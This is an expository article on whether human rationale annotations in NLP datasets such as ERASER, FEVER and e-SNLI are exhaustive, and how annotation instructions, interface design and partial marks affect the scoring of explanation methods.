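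The opposing view is that leaving out a reason is an error. Its best support comes from cases where people act on an explanation. Suppose a website removes a comment containing two insults but highlights only one. The commenter deletes that insult and reposts the comment, and the website removes it again. The highlighted insult was sufficient grounds for removal, but the commenter needed to know about both.

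The same problem affects scoring. If a text contains two insults and either one justifies the label, a model that picks the insult the annotator didn't mark gets zero precision and zero recall, even though its reason is as good as the annotator's. Wiegreffe and Marasović accept that a dataset with only one explanation per example can unfairly penalise a plausible alternative.

If every omission counted as an error, many ordinary justifications would be wrong. Someone who says they liked a film because the script was brilliant has not made a mistake by leaving out the acting. Annotators would also struggle to know when they had finished, because it isn't clear how weak evidence can be and still count.

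Whether an omission is an error depends on the question the annotator was asked. If a comment contains two insults, citing one correctly answers "Why is this comment a personal attack?" but only partly answers "What would have to be removed for it to stop being one?" Wiegreffe and Marasović are therefore right that a valid rationale need not be exhaustive. However, exhaustiveness is useful for more than measuring faithfulness, because a commenter who wants to remove the attacks needs to know all of them. Marking only one of two attacks is an error if the annotator was told to mark every attack, but not if they were asked only for a justification.

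### What completeness means for free-text explanations

A free-text explanation is complete if it states every premise that the conclusion needs. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as logically valid if the conclusion follows from the explanation together with the original premise.

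This is much closer to sufficiency than to exhaustiveness. Someone can prove that *The Glass Harbour*'s author was born in Norway from sentences 1 and 2 without mentioning sentence 4. The argument is complete because it has no gaps, even though another argument would also have worked.

Everyday explanations usually have gaps. Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, contrasts them with an early philosophical account in which an explanation is an argument that deduces what happened from natural laws and the circumstances. Someone who explains a forest fire by mentioning lightning leaves out the oxygen and assumes the listener knows that lightning can start fires. Explanations single out some causes as relevant and often rely on unstated knowledge.

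Tan argues that human explanations are "necessarily incomplete" because people do not start from axioms and set out every step. Even in his own step-by-step explanation of why *No Way Out* was released in 1997, he does not state that 1997 is a year.

People find some explanations more complete than others. Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, propose that an explanation seems complete when people can fit it into a single mental model of causes and effects. Khemlani's summary of a later paper, *New theory on explanatory completeness*, reports five studies in support of the theory. If the theory is right, annotators may feel finished once the parts of an explanation fit together, without noticing a premise they filled in themselves.

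Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that even scientists' explanations are rarely, if ever, complete. They describe how Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable, but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. In reply, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, object that understanding should be judged by whether it is adequate for its purpose. The purpose of an explanation dataset determines which premises annotators can leave out. A human reader can supply the fact that a violin is an instrument, but a program that checks formal proofs needs it stated.

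### Checking free-text explanations for logical validity

Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested explanations from three datasets against this strict standard. WorldTree and QASC contain science questions, and QASC limits each explanation to two facts. From e-SNLI, they used only sentence pairs where the first sentence is supposed to establish the second.

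They rewrote each example as a set of premises and a conclusion, then translated these into formal logic. Two researchers in language processing and semantics judged whether the conclusion followed and, if not, what had gone wrong. On examples that both judged, they agreed on the verdict 70% of the time for WorldTree and QASC and 75% for e-SNLI.

| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
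| Valid, every premise needed | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 27% | 8% | 31% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 39% | 22% | 18% |
| Logical error | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| No discernible argument | 16% | 35% | 10% |

On average across the datasets, 58% of the explanations were invalid. Valentino and colleagues give the sample size as 100 per dataset, but their percentages correspond to 49 explanations from WorldTree and 51 from each of the others. With samples that small, each dataset's share of valid explanations is uncertain by about 12 to 14 percentage points either way.

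An explanation can be called "invalid" for a serious fault or a minor one. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation gives six facts, including that seed type is inherited and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. To make the argument valid, Valentino and colleagues first had to read the fact about acquired characteristics as meaning that the environment affects only those characteristics. They then had to add that if a change in the environment affects a trait, the environment affects that trait. Hardly anyone would need to be told this, so it would be harsh to call the explanation wrong for leaving it out.

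Other explanations have faults that adding an obvious premise would not fix. In QASC, one explanation for why chordates belong to the vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. By the same reasoning, any two groups that shared a feature would belong together. If we accept explanations that lack only a plausible premise, the average failure rate falls from 58% to 32%, but it is still 53% for QASC.

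Even the valid explanations are not always informative. Valentino and colleagues found that many in e-SNLI merely repeat the conclusion, like the one about men attending a festival, and that the conclusion often follows from the first sentence alone.

They also checked whether explanations in the two question-answering datasets ruled out other plausible answers, and found that 27% in WorldTree and 49% in QASC did not. One QASC question asks what plants require for reproduction and gives "animals" as the correct answer, although "energy" and "sunlight" are also among the choices. The explanation, that animals probably disperse the seeds, does not rule out sunlight.

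Checking explanations by hand takes time and trained semanticists, so Quan and colleagues automated the work. A language model translates an explanation into formal logic, and a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, tests whether the conclusion follows from it. If the proof fails, the language model uses the failed step to revise the explanation, up to ten times. With GPT-4, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

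The low starting figures make the human explanations look worse than they were, because many failures came from syntax errors in the translation. A follow-up, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), improved the translation and the feedback. With its best model, the pass rate rose from 41% to 95% on e-SNLI, from 17% to 90% on QASC and from 7% to 73% on WorldTree.

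In one example from the follow-up, a man and a woman sit on a park bench, and the conclusion is that people are outside. The explanation, "A man and woman are at the park", fails because it does not connect being at a park with being outside. Once a proof succeeds, the system keeps only the sentences the proof used, which removes redundant premises as well as gaps.

A proof can reach a correct conclusion from a false premise, such as "All animals are mammals", so Quan and colleagues have the language model check words such as "all" and "some" against world knowledge. They also test whether the premises contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The revised explanations may be better reference arguments than the originals, but they are poorer evidence of how people explain, because the language model has added premises that the annotators felt no need to write.

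## What existing datasets asked for and how much they left unmarked

The second premise, that the marks cover all the reasons for the label, is often false because annotators for most of the best-known rationale datasets were not asked to mark them all.

### Guidelines that allowed skimming

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark "the most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see the film or, in a negative review, not to see it. Annotators had to mark enough "to provide convincing support" for the label, but Zaidan and colleagues also told them, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything". Annotators who kept going back to a paragraph to look for more were probably doing too much work, according to the guidelines. They could also skim parts that seemed unlikely to contain rationales, such as a plot summary, even if they occasionally missed one.

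This advice is sensible for annotators giving hints to a learning algorithm, but it leaves each annotator to decide when the support is convincing enough. Of two paid students who worked from the same guidelines, one marked an average of 5.0 passages per review and the other 10.1.

When Zaidan and colleagues deleted the marked passages from the training reviews, an ordinary classifier trained on the remaining text did much worse on new reviews. They concluded that, even with marks like these, the passages often covered most of the evidence the classifier could use. However, the classifier only took account of which words occurred in a review, so it could not have used evidence that depends on context, such as sarcasm, whether or not it was marked.

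### ERASER's second round of marking

The seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues put into ERASER have texts ranging from pairs of short sentences to medical articles of nearly 4,800 tokens. Five are the film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI. The sixth, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia article. The seventh, Evidence Inference, consists of articles about clinical trials, with questions about whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or did neither, compared with an alternative.

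DeYoung and colleagues considered the marks in FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI "more or less" exhaustive. For the other three datasets, they hired people to mark all the evidence in a sample of documents.

| Dataset | Annotators | Documents | Annotators per document | Average time per document | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 200 | 2 | 5 minutes | $8.50 an hour |
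| Evidence Inference | Medical professionals | 125 | 1 | 31 minutes | $13 a document |
| BoolQ | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 199 | 3 | 21 minutes | $1.50 a document |

The BoolQ workers earned about $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues say they had intended to pay more but underestimated how long the task would take.

Exhaustive marking is slow. Annotators who had to find everything took more than twice as long as Zaidan's two students, who needed roughly two minutes to label and mark a review under the looser guidelines. For long technical texts, exhaustive marking soon becomes prohibitively expensive. Evidence Inference has about 2,400 articles, so one pass through all of them, at about half an hour each, would take about 1,250 hours and cost about $31,000. That pass would cover little more than one of the roughly four questions per article.

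### How much more text the second annotators marked

DeYoung and colleagues report how much of the text the original and the exhaustive marks each cover in the validation data, which researchers use to tune their models. Dividing their total numbers of marked passages by the number of examples gives the average per example. They do not report this comparison for BoolQ.

| | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, exhaustive | Evidence Inference, original | Evidence Inference, exhaustive |
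|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 150 | 50 | 972 | 101 |
| Share of text marked | 7.45% | 19.10% | 1.38% | 4.47% |
| Passages per example | 7.6 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens per passage | 6.6 | 12.8 | 40.3 | 35.2 |

In the film reviews, the second annotators marked about one and a half times as many passages as the original annotators, and each passage was nearly twice as long. Some of the extra length may be context, such as "the story is" before "painfully dull", so the percentages may overstate how many reasons the original annotators left unmarked.

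In the trial articles, the passages became slightly shorter but nearly four times as numerous, so context words cannot account for the difference. The difference is what one would expect from the original instructions. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues had doctors answer each question and mark "a snippet of text" that supported the answer (*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, 2019). A trial report may give the same result in the abstract, the results section and the discussion, and a doctor who marked any one of them had followed the instructions.

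When Lehman and colleagues trained models on these snippets, they still treated every unmarked token as a negative example. If an article stated the same result twice and annotators marked only one statement, the models were trained to treat the other as non-evidence.

The instructions only partly explain the gaps. In both datasets, the exhaustive samples are small and contain different texts from the original samples. The annotators also changed. One of the researchers marked the original film reviews, while two hired readers marked each review in the second round. The way researchers combine two people's marks affects the total. To isolate the effect of the instructions, similar annotators would have to mark the same texts under different instructions.

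The share of text that is marked does not by itself show whether the marks are exhaustive. Carton and colleagues found that 11.3% of the text in the film reviews is marked, and they say this low share is consistent with their expectation that the marks are incomplete. But the exhaustive marks on the trial articles cover even less of the text, only 4.47%, because most of a trial article has no bearing on any one question.

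### What partial marks do to a score

The average film review in ERASER has 774 tokens, treated here as words. An annotator who marked 7.45% of such a review would mark 58 words, and one who marked 19.10% would mark 148. If the 148 words include the 58 and are all the evidence, the first annotator would have left 90 words of evidence unmarked.

A model that picks exactly the 148 exhaustively marked words has a precision of 58/148, or 0.39, against the partial marks, because 90 words of real evidence count as errors. Its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.56. Against the exhaustive marks, its F1 is 1. A model that picks only the 58 partially marked words has an F1 of 1 against the partial marks and 0.56 against the exhaustive marks.

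| What the model picks | F1 against partial marks | F1 against exhaustive marks |
|---|---|---|
| All 148 words of evidence | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Only the 58 words in the partial marks | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Those 58 words and 58 irrelevant ones | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 58 of the other 90 words of evidence | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The third model's result is the most worrying. Half of what it picks is irrelevant, perhaps plot summary, and it misses most of the evidence, yet it scores higher against the partial marks than the model that found all the evidence and nothing else. Partial marks can therefore rank models wrongly as well as lower their scores.

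ERASER added exhaustive marks only to its test reviews. The training reviews still have Zaidan's partial marks, which cover 9.35% of the text, so a model that learns to reproduce those marks accurately will lose recall on the test reviews.

### Verdicts on nine datasets

Annotators usually answer a concrete proxy question, such as which words would persuade someone to see a film, rather than the direct question "Why does this text have this label?" The table paraphrases the proxy question for each ERASER dataset and for two others that Carton and colleagues analysed. The last three columns show whether each group of researchers considered the original marks exhaustive, with a dash where they gave no verdict.

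| Dataset | Proxy question | Granularity | DeYoung and colleagues | Carton and colleagues | Wiegreffe and Marasović |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Which words would tell someone to see the film, or not to? | Words or phrases | No | No | No, citing DeYoung |
| Evidence Inference | Which snippet supports your answer? | Passage of any length | No | – | No, citing DeYoung |
| BoolQ | Which passage contains enough information to answer? | Passage | No | – | – |
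| FEVER | Which sentences would be enough to believe or reject the claim? | Sentence | More or less | No | Note the conflict |
| MultiRC | Which sentences does the question depend on? | Sentence | More or less | Yes, then no | – |
| CoS-E | Which words in the question justify the given answer? | Words or phrases | More or less | – | – |
| e-SNLI | Which words are essential to the relation between the sentences? | Word | More or less | Yes | No |
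| WikiAttack | Which parts of the comment are personal attacks? | Words or phrases | – | Yes | – |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | How positive or negative is this phrase? | Phrase | – | Yes | – |

The researchers agree about the film reviews, where Zaidan's guidelines leave no room for doubt. They disagree most clearly about FEVER and e-SNLI.

A verdict of "yes" means that researchers expected a dataset's rationales to be exhaustive, but individual rationales may not be. Carton and colleagues considered WikiAttack exhaustive because they understood that annotators had to identify every personal attack. Yet in one of their own example comments, the annotator marked one attack and missed another.

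Only DeYoung and colleagues judge whether CoS-E's rationales are exhaustive, and their "more or less" seems generous. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, asked one worker per example to mark only "relevant words in the question". They noticed that some workers justified an answer by ruling out the others, in which case part of the evidence was in the answer choices, which workers could not mark.

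Rajani and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to choose among three answers. It was right 63.8% of the time when given the whole question, but only 53.0% when given just the highlighted words. The other words evidently helped, though some may have done so only by making the highlighted ones intelligible.

### FEVER: two instructions that pull apart

FEVER's annotators worked from a step-by-step guide, which *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) prints in full. They read through a Wikipedia page looking for relevant sentences. If a sentence settled the claim by itself, they recorded it and kept looking to the end of the page. Anyone who followed this step carefully would record every sentence on the page that was sufficient alone.

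If a sentence was not enough on its own, however, annotators had to add only "the minimal amount of supporting information". Where several entries were equally relevant, such as a list of films, they had to select only the first. Thorne and colleagues also advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

DeYoung's conclusion fits the first of these instructions and Carton's fits the second. The evidence favours Carton. For 1% of the data, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The experts' set included 95% of the sentences the ordinary annotators had marked, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the experts' sentences. The worst omissions involved claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly about films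 he had appeared in.

The share of evidence missing from ERASER's version of FEVER may differ from 28%, because DeYoung and colleagues kept only claims whose evidence was in a single document, while the experts could look anywhere in Wikipedia. An annotator who missed a sentence on another page may still have marked all the evidence on the page that ERASER uses.

Thorne and colleagues did not expect annotators to mark all the evidence, and they designed their main score accordingly. They stored each minimal set of evidence sentences separately, and a system earned credit if it gave the right verdict and found any one complete set, even if it missed the others. A system could still lose precision for finding a set the annotators had overlooked, so Thorne and colleagues recommended having people check sentences that systems picked but annotators had not.

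*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes how, after a public competition, volunteers and organizers checked sentences that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of evidence for claims that already had a verdict, and 280 of these sets were single sentences. They also found evidence that settled 87 claims which annotators had labelled as impossible to settle. Evidence is missing less often in FEVER as a whole, because the organizers deliberately favoured claims that many systems had apparently got wrong. Some of those apparent errors were the annotators' omissions.

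### e-SNLI: essential words or all relevant words

Carton and colleagues expected the e-SNLI marks to be exhaustive because the texts are short and because, they said, annotators had to identify all relevant tokens. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes narrower instructions. Annotators had to highlight the words they considered "essential" for the relation between the two sentences. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged them to focus on what was not obvious and to ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeated.

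The rules differed by label. For a contradiction, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For an entailment, they had to mark at least one word in the premise, and marking the hypothesis as well was encouraged but optional, according to Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). For a neutral pair, they were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis. Annotators could follow all these rules and still leave relevant words unmarked, and for neutral pairs they had to leave out any relevant words in the premise.

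Wiegreffe and Marasović reach the right conclusion, although one of their two arguments needs an extra step. They point out that Camburu and colleagues accepted explanations of neutral and contradictory pairs that gave only one piece of evidence, but that rule applied to the sentence the annotator wrote, not to the highlighted words.

The highlighting and writing tasks were linked, however, because annotators had to build their sentence from the words they had highlighted and reuse at least half of them with the same spelling. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child on a swing and a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is about a young mother playing with her daughter. The annotator wrote that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. Either point alone would have been acceptable. Someone who planned to mention only the daughter had no reason to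 highlight "mother", and each extra highlighted word would have made the sentence harder to write.

Annotators seem to have taken such shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations and found an error rate of 19.55% for entailment. The rules for entailment required annotators to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise. One cause of the errors was that annotators, who had an incentive to write less, often gave only one of the arguments needed.

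### Marks first made for another purpose

Some rationales were by-products of collecting other annotations. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), for example, calls the e-SNLI highlights "a side product" of collecting written explanations.

MultiRC's marked sentences served to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer. Carton and colleagues list them as exhaustive because each rationale contains the two to four sentences required to answer the question, but later in the same paper they say they expected the dataset not to be exhaustive. The first description confuses sufficiency with exhaustiveness. If a question can be answered by combining sentences 1 and 2, marking those two is enough for the check. Sentences 5 and 6 might together provide the same answer, but the people checking the question would have had no reason to record them.

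For *BoolQ* (2019), annotators found a passage in a Wikipedia article with "enough information to answer the question". Models received only that passage, partly to avoid conflicting answers from different paragraphs of the same article. DeYoung and colleagues later searched an archived copy of Wikipedia for the articles, located the passages in them, and used the passages as rationales. This restored the text that had been left out, including any other paragraph that answered the question.

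The Stanford Sentiment Treebank differs because its annotators did not mark rationales. Short extracts from film reviews were split into phrases, from single words up to the whole extract, and crowdworkers rated how positive or negative each phrase was. Carton and colleagues derived rationales from these ratings by including a phrase if its rating, on a scale from −2 to 2, was further from zero than the rating of any smaller phrase inside it.

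Suppose workers rate "dull" at −1, "painfully dull" at −2 and "the story is painfully dull" at −2. The rule selects "painfully dull" because it is stronger than either of its words, but not the longer clause, which is no stronger. Workers rated every phrase, so they could not skim past one or stop early, and the resulting rationales cover 34.6% of the words. However, no worker judged which phrases were the reasons for the overall rating. As Carton and colleagues state it, the rule also uses only a phrase's strength and not its direction, so "fine" could enter the rationale for a negative extract.

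### How researchers word the request

Wiegreffe and Marasović found that most dataset papers summarize the annotators' instructions instead of printing them. In these summaries, annotators marked words "justifying", "indicating" or "supporting" the label, or words that were "essential", "useful" or "relevant" to it. The label depends on an essential word, while a relevant word may be one of many, so an annotator could reasonably mark much more text when asked for relevant words. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that guessing from such summaries whether marks are exhaustive is error-prone, and ask researchers to publish the exact instructions or the annotation interface.

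A table hosted by Utrecht University lists 29 datasets of human explanations published between 2007 and 2022, and gives some form of the instructions for 22 of them. By a rough count, only one of those 22 sets of instructions explicitly asked for everything. For a 2020 dataset of Yelp reviews, Sen and colleagues had workers highlight "(ALL) the words" that indicated the sentiment.

The instructions for several datasets explicitly asked for less than all the evidence. Annotators of aviation safety reports received the same advice as Zaidan's, not to go out of their way to mark everything. The instructions for a set of scientific articles asked for the most important words and phrases, "but not all". For newspaper comments, workers had to choose a number of words within a fixed range, so they had to leave out evidence whenever there was more than the range allowed. Most of the other instructions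 asked for the parts that support, explain or justify the label, without indicating whether one good reason is enough.

The wording of the instructions also has to cover labels that depend on something being absent. *NLI4CT* (2023), a dataset of statements about clinical trials, comes with its annotation guide, which the researchers revised after a pilot of 100 examples. For a statement that a trial has no placebo arm, annotators must give the whole relevant section of the trial report as evidence. Annotators can therefore mark exhaustive evidence for an absence, but their marking is less precise about where that evidence lies. A model that picked only the list of treatment groups, where most readers would look, would score badly on recall.

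## How instructions, interfaces and recruitment change what people mark

Datasets with different instructions also have different texts and annotators, so comparing them can't show how much the instructions matter. Two experiments kept the texts the same and changed the instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that people marked more than twice as many words under one instruction as under another. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, found that six wordings of the instructions made no significant difference to how much people marked, but that removing one feature of the marking tool cut the amount by more than half.

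### Seven instructions for the same texts

Chiang and Lee used 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 film-review sentences from SST-2, the positive/negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They chose texts whose labels were correct and easy to predict. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each text with its correct label and judged whether each word was important. Three workers marked each text under each instruction.

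Four of the seven instructions were deliberately vague. They asked workers to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the label or are "critical" for predicting it. A fifth told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the label. The other two repeated the vague request for parts that support the label and added four worked examples. The examples had only the most telling words marked in one version and longer, continuous passages marked in the other.

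The table shows the share of words that workers marked and how many of those were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is").

| Instruction | SST-2: words marked | SST-2: stop words among them | CoS-E: words marked | CoS-E: stop words among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
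| Parts that support the label | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
| Words whose removal would lower confidence | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Parts that support it, with short examples | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Parts that support it, with long examples | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

In an 18-word sentence, 21% is about four words and 45% is about eight. The removal test produced the shortest marks on both datasets, with the fewest stop words, as Chiang and Lee had expected. Deleting "the" from a negative review would make few people less sure that it was negative.

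The vague wordings had no consistent effect. Asking for "parts" did not reliably produce longer marks than asking for "words", although Chiang and Lee had hoped it would. Replacing "support" with "critical" reduced the amount marked in one of the four comparisons and increased it in the other three.

On SST-2, workers who saw no examples marked 32% of the text. Adding long examples to the same request raised the share to 45%. Short examples did not lower it, as workers who saw them marked 36%.

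The removal test is precise, but it is a poor way to collect exhaustive rationales. If either of two pieces of praise settles the label, removing one of them leaves a worker just as confident, so the test gives no reason to mark either. (In practice workers would have to mark something, because Chiang and Lee rejected annotations with no marked words.)

Chiang and Lee also calculated Cohen's kappa between pairs of workers. On SST-2, workers agreed most when they all applied the removal test. Agreement was much lower under every other instruction, including the two with examples. Agreement between workers following different instructions was mostly poor, though marks from the removal test matched the others fairly well on average. Chiang and Lee suggest that this is because the removal-test marks tended to be a subset of what other workers marked. Since agreement was highest under the instruction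 that led workers to leave out the most words, high agreement does not show that marks are complete.

Most of these patterns of agreement did not recur on CoS-E, where workers agreed more in general. Chiang and Lee suggest that this is because the questions are shorter and people share common sense more than they share opinions about films.

### How the instruction changed the winning method

Chiang and Lee then used the marks to score five explanation methods, all applied to the same BERT model. Three use gradients, which measure how much the model's score for the correct label would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. The Gradient method takes the size of that effect for each word. Smooth Gradient averages the effect over several copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the effect along a path from a blank input to the real one.

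Each method ranks all the words in a sentence, so Chiang and Lee took only the top-ranked words as its explanation, using the average number of words the three workers had marked, rounded down. If the workers marked three, four and six words, the explanation was the method's top four words. For each sentence, they calculated kappa between the explanation and each worker's marks and kept the highest of the three values. They then averaged these highest values over the 100 sentences.

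The results for SST-2, arranged here by how much the workers marked, were:

| Instruction | Words marked | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Smooth Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Words, critical | 29% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Parts, support | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Words, support | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Parts, support, short examples | 36% | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
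| Parts, critical | 38% | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Parts, support, long examples | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Integrated Gradients scores 0.47 to Gradient's 0.42 when workers apply the removal test, but 0.34 to Gradient's 0.41 when they have seen long examples. The examples alone reverse the ranking, so two researchers who each collected only one of these sets of marks would have drawn opposite conclusions. When workers are asked to mark the parts that support the label, Integrated Gradients scores higher than Gradient without examples (0.42 to 0.39) and lower with either kind of example.

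The amount people mark seems to explain much of this. As it rises, the score for Integrated Gradients falls almost steadily, while the score for Gradient hardly changes. This may be because Integrated Gradients ranks a few obviously important words at the top but ranks the rest less accurately. Longer human marks make the method's explanation longer too, so more of those poorly ranked words would count toward the score.

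This doesn't show that Gradient would score best against exhaustive marks. The extra words workers marked under the long examples include many stop words, so the workers may have been adding context to the same reasons rather than finding new ones. Chiang and Lee also give no margins of error, and with 100 sentences a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. The gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 in opposite directions are harder to attribute to chance.

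Occlusion, another of the five methods, hides one word at a time and measures how far the model's score falls. Although this is close to what people imagine in the removal test, occlusion scored only 0.34 under that test, no better than under the vague request for parts that support the label, and well below all three gradient methods. The words people think would matter if removed evidently differ from those whose removal lowers the model's score.

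On CoS-E the ranking was the same under all seven instructions, with Gradient scoring between 0.55 and 0.61 and Integrated Gradients between 0.29 and 0.36. Chiang and Lee suggest that the methods behaved differently there because the model was much weaker, with 48.5% accuracy compared with 91.2% on SST-2. That may be part of the reason, but Gradient agreed with people better on CoS-E than on SST-2, despite the weaker model.

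### Six wordings and one change to the tool

Sullivan and colleagues recruited 332 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Everyone read the same ten film reviews, which totalled 2,254 words and ranged from effusive praise to a plot summary with hardly any opinion. Unlike Chiang and Lee's workers, the participants chose the label themselves and then marked the text that supported it. They could click on single words or drag across several. Each person worked under one condition, and the analysis included 18 people per condition.

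In the first phase, 119 participants received one of six wordings:

- A neutral request for "the most important words and phrases" that suggest the label.
- The same request, restricted to words that would suggest the same label in other reviews.
- The neutral request with a target of 10% to 20% of the words.
- The same target with a live counter of the percentage marked.
- Zaidan's request for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it.
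- A request, adapted from Sen's dataset of Yelp reviews, for "ALL words and phrases" that would suggest the label.

The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on how the instructions were worded, and the differences were not significant. The targets may have had little effect because people were already marking roughly the target amount. The amount marked varied far more between individuals than between wordings. Among those who received Zaidan's request, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

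The result for "ALL" matters most for the second premise, that the marks cover all the reasons. People asked to mark everything did not mark significantly more than people asked for the most important words, and they largely marked the same ones. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many of the 18 participants in each condition chose each word, then correlated these counts between conditions. The correlation between Sen's wording and Zaidan's was 0.95, the highest for any pair.

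The word "ALL" may not make people search for more evidence, or the most important words in these reviews may already be nearly all of it. The first explanation seems more likely, because when DeYoung and colleagues paid readers to mark film reviews exhaustively, the marks covered 19.1% of the text. That is well above any of Sullivan's medians, although the reviews and the readers were different.

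However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 18 people per group and the individual variation Sullivan and colleagues observed, the difference between two groups' averages is uncertain by roughly three to five percentage points either way. An increase in the share from 12% to 14% due to an instruction could easily have gone undetected.

In the last phase, Sullivan and colleagues kept Zaidan's wording but removed the ability to drag. Participants could still mark any phrase by clicking each word in it. The median share marked fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. It was 4.5% in a third group, which also couldn't drag and was asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

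One review begins by calling its subject "the worst movie I have seen". All 18 people in each group marked "worst". Nine of those who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Among those who had to click, three marked the whole phrase when asked for "words and phrases", and one did when asked only for "words". Single words made up 46.8% of the passages marked by clicking when people were asked for "words and phrases", and 71.0% when they were asked only for "words".

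Participants also marked different kinds of words. Adjectives made up 17.1% of the marked words with dragging, fewer than nouns or verbs, but 37.4% with clicking and the request for "words". This second group still marked 22.0% of all the adjectives in the reviews, but no more than 6.7% of any other part of speech.

Some of the words they left out added little, since "worst" is nearly as damning as "worst movie I have seen". But they also left out words that the marked word needed in order to count as a reason. The same review ends by joking that the only reason to watch the film would be if every other film on earth "had been destroyed". Most participants who could not drag and had to deal with this sentence marked only "destroyed", which could just as well describe the plot of a good disaster film. Sullivan and colleagues did not show the shorter marks to new readers to see whether they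 were still sufficient.

### Evidence for both labels

In the middle phase of the experiment, Sullivan and colleagues tested whether people could also mark the evidence against their own label. Participants who had marked the words supporting a positive label, for example, were then asked for words that "might instead suggest the review is negative". The researchers tried this with three of the six wordings, alongside the ordinary one-sided versions.

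The median participant marked 10.3% to 12.9% of the words as supporting evidence and another 3.5% to 4.8% as opposing evidence. Annotations that record only supporting evidence therefore leave out a fair amount of text that readers see as opposing.

Not all of the marked counter-evidence is real. Under two of the three wordings, more than 70% of participants marked the same word for both sides at least once. In "the story was not very interesting", for example, someone could mark the whole clause as negative and "interesting" as positive. "Interesting" usually signals praise, but here it isn't evidence that the reviewer liked the story. Anyone using two-sided marks to study how readers weigh praise against criticism would first have to remove such cases.

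Some annotations seem to come from people looking for something to mark. One review calls its film the worst ever and warns fans of the actor Michael Madsen not to watch it. Under each of two wordings of the instructions, seven of the 18 participants marked "Madsen fans" as positive evidence. Only two did so when the instructions asked for words that would also be positive in other reviews. Participants had to mark at least one word per review before they could continue. If this rule also applied to opposing evidence, some of them had to mark positive evidence in a review that had none.

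### What the marks cost

Choosing a label and marking the evidence for it took about 2.5 times as long as choosing a label alone, and marking evidence for both sides took about 3.8 times as long. In the time it takes to label and mark 400 reviews, annotators could label 1,000. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that rationales are worth collecting only if they are more useful than those extra labels. That comparison applies only to rationales used as training data, because labels can't serve as reference answers for scoring explanations.

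McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues found in *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* that giving rationales took workers almost no extra time. The workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment. Giving an excerpt took longer at first, but the difference disappeared among workers who completed at least 20 tasks. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people have to find such a passage anyway to judge the page.

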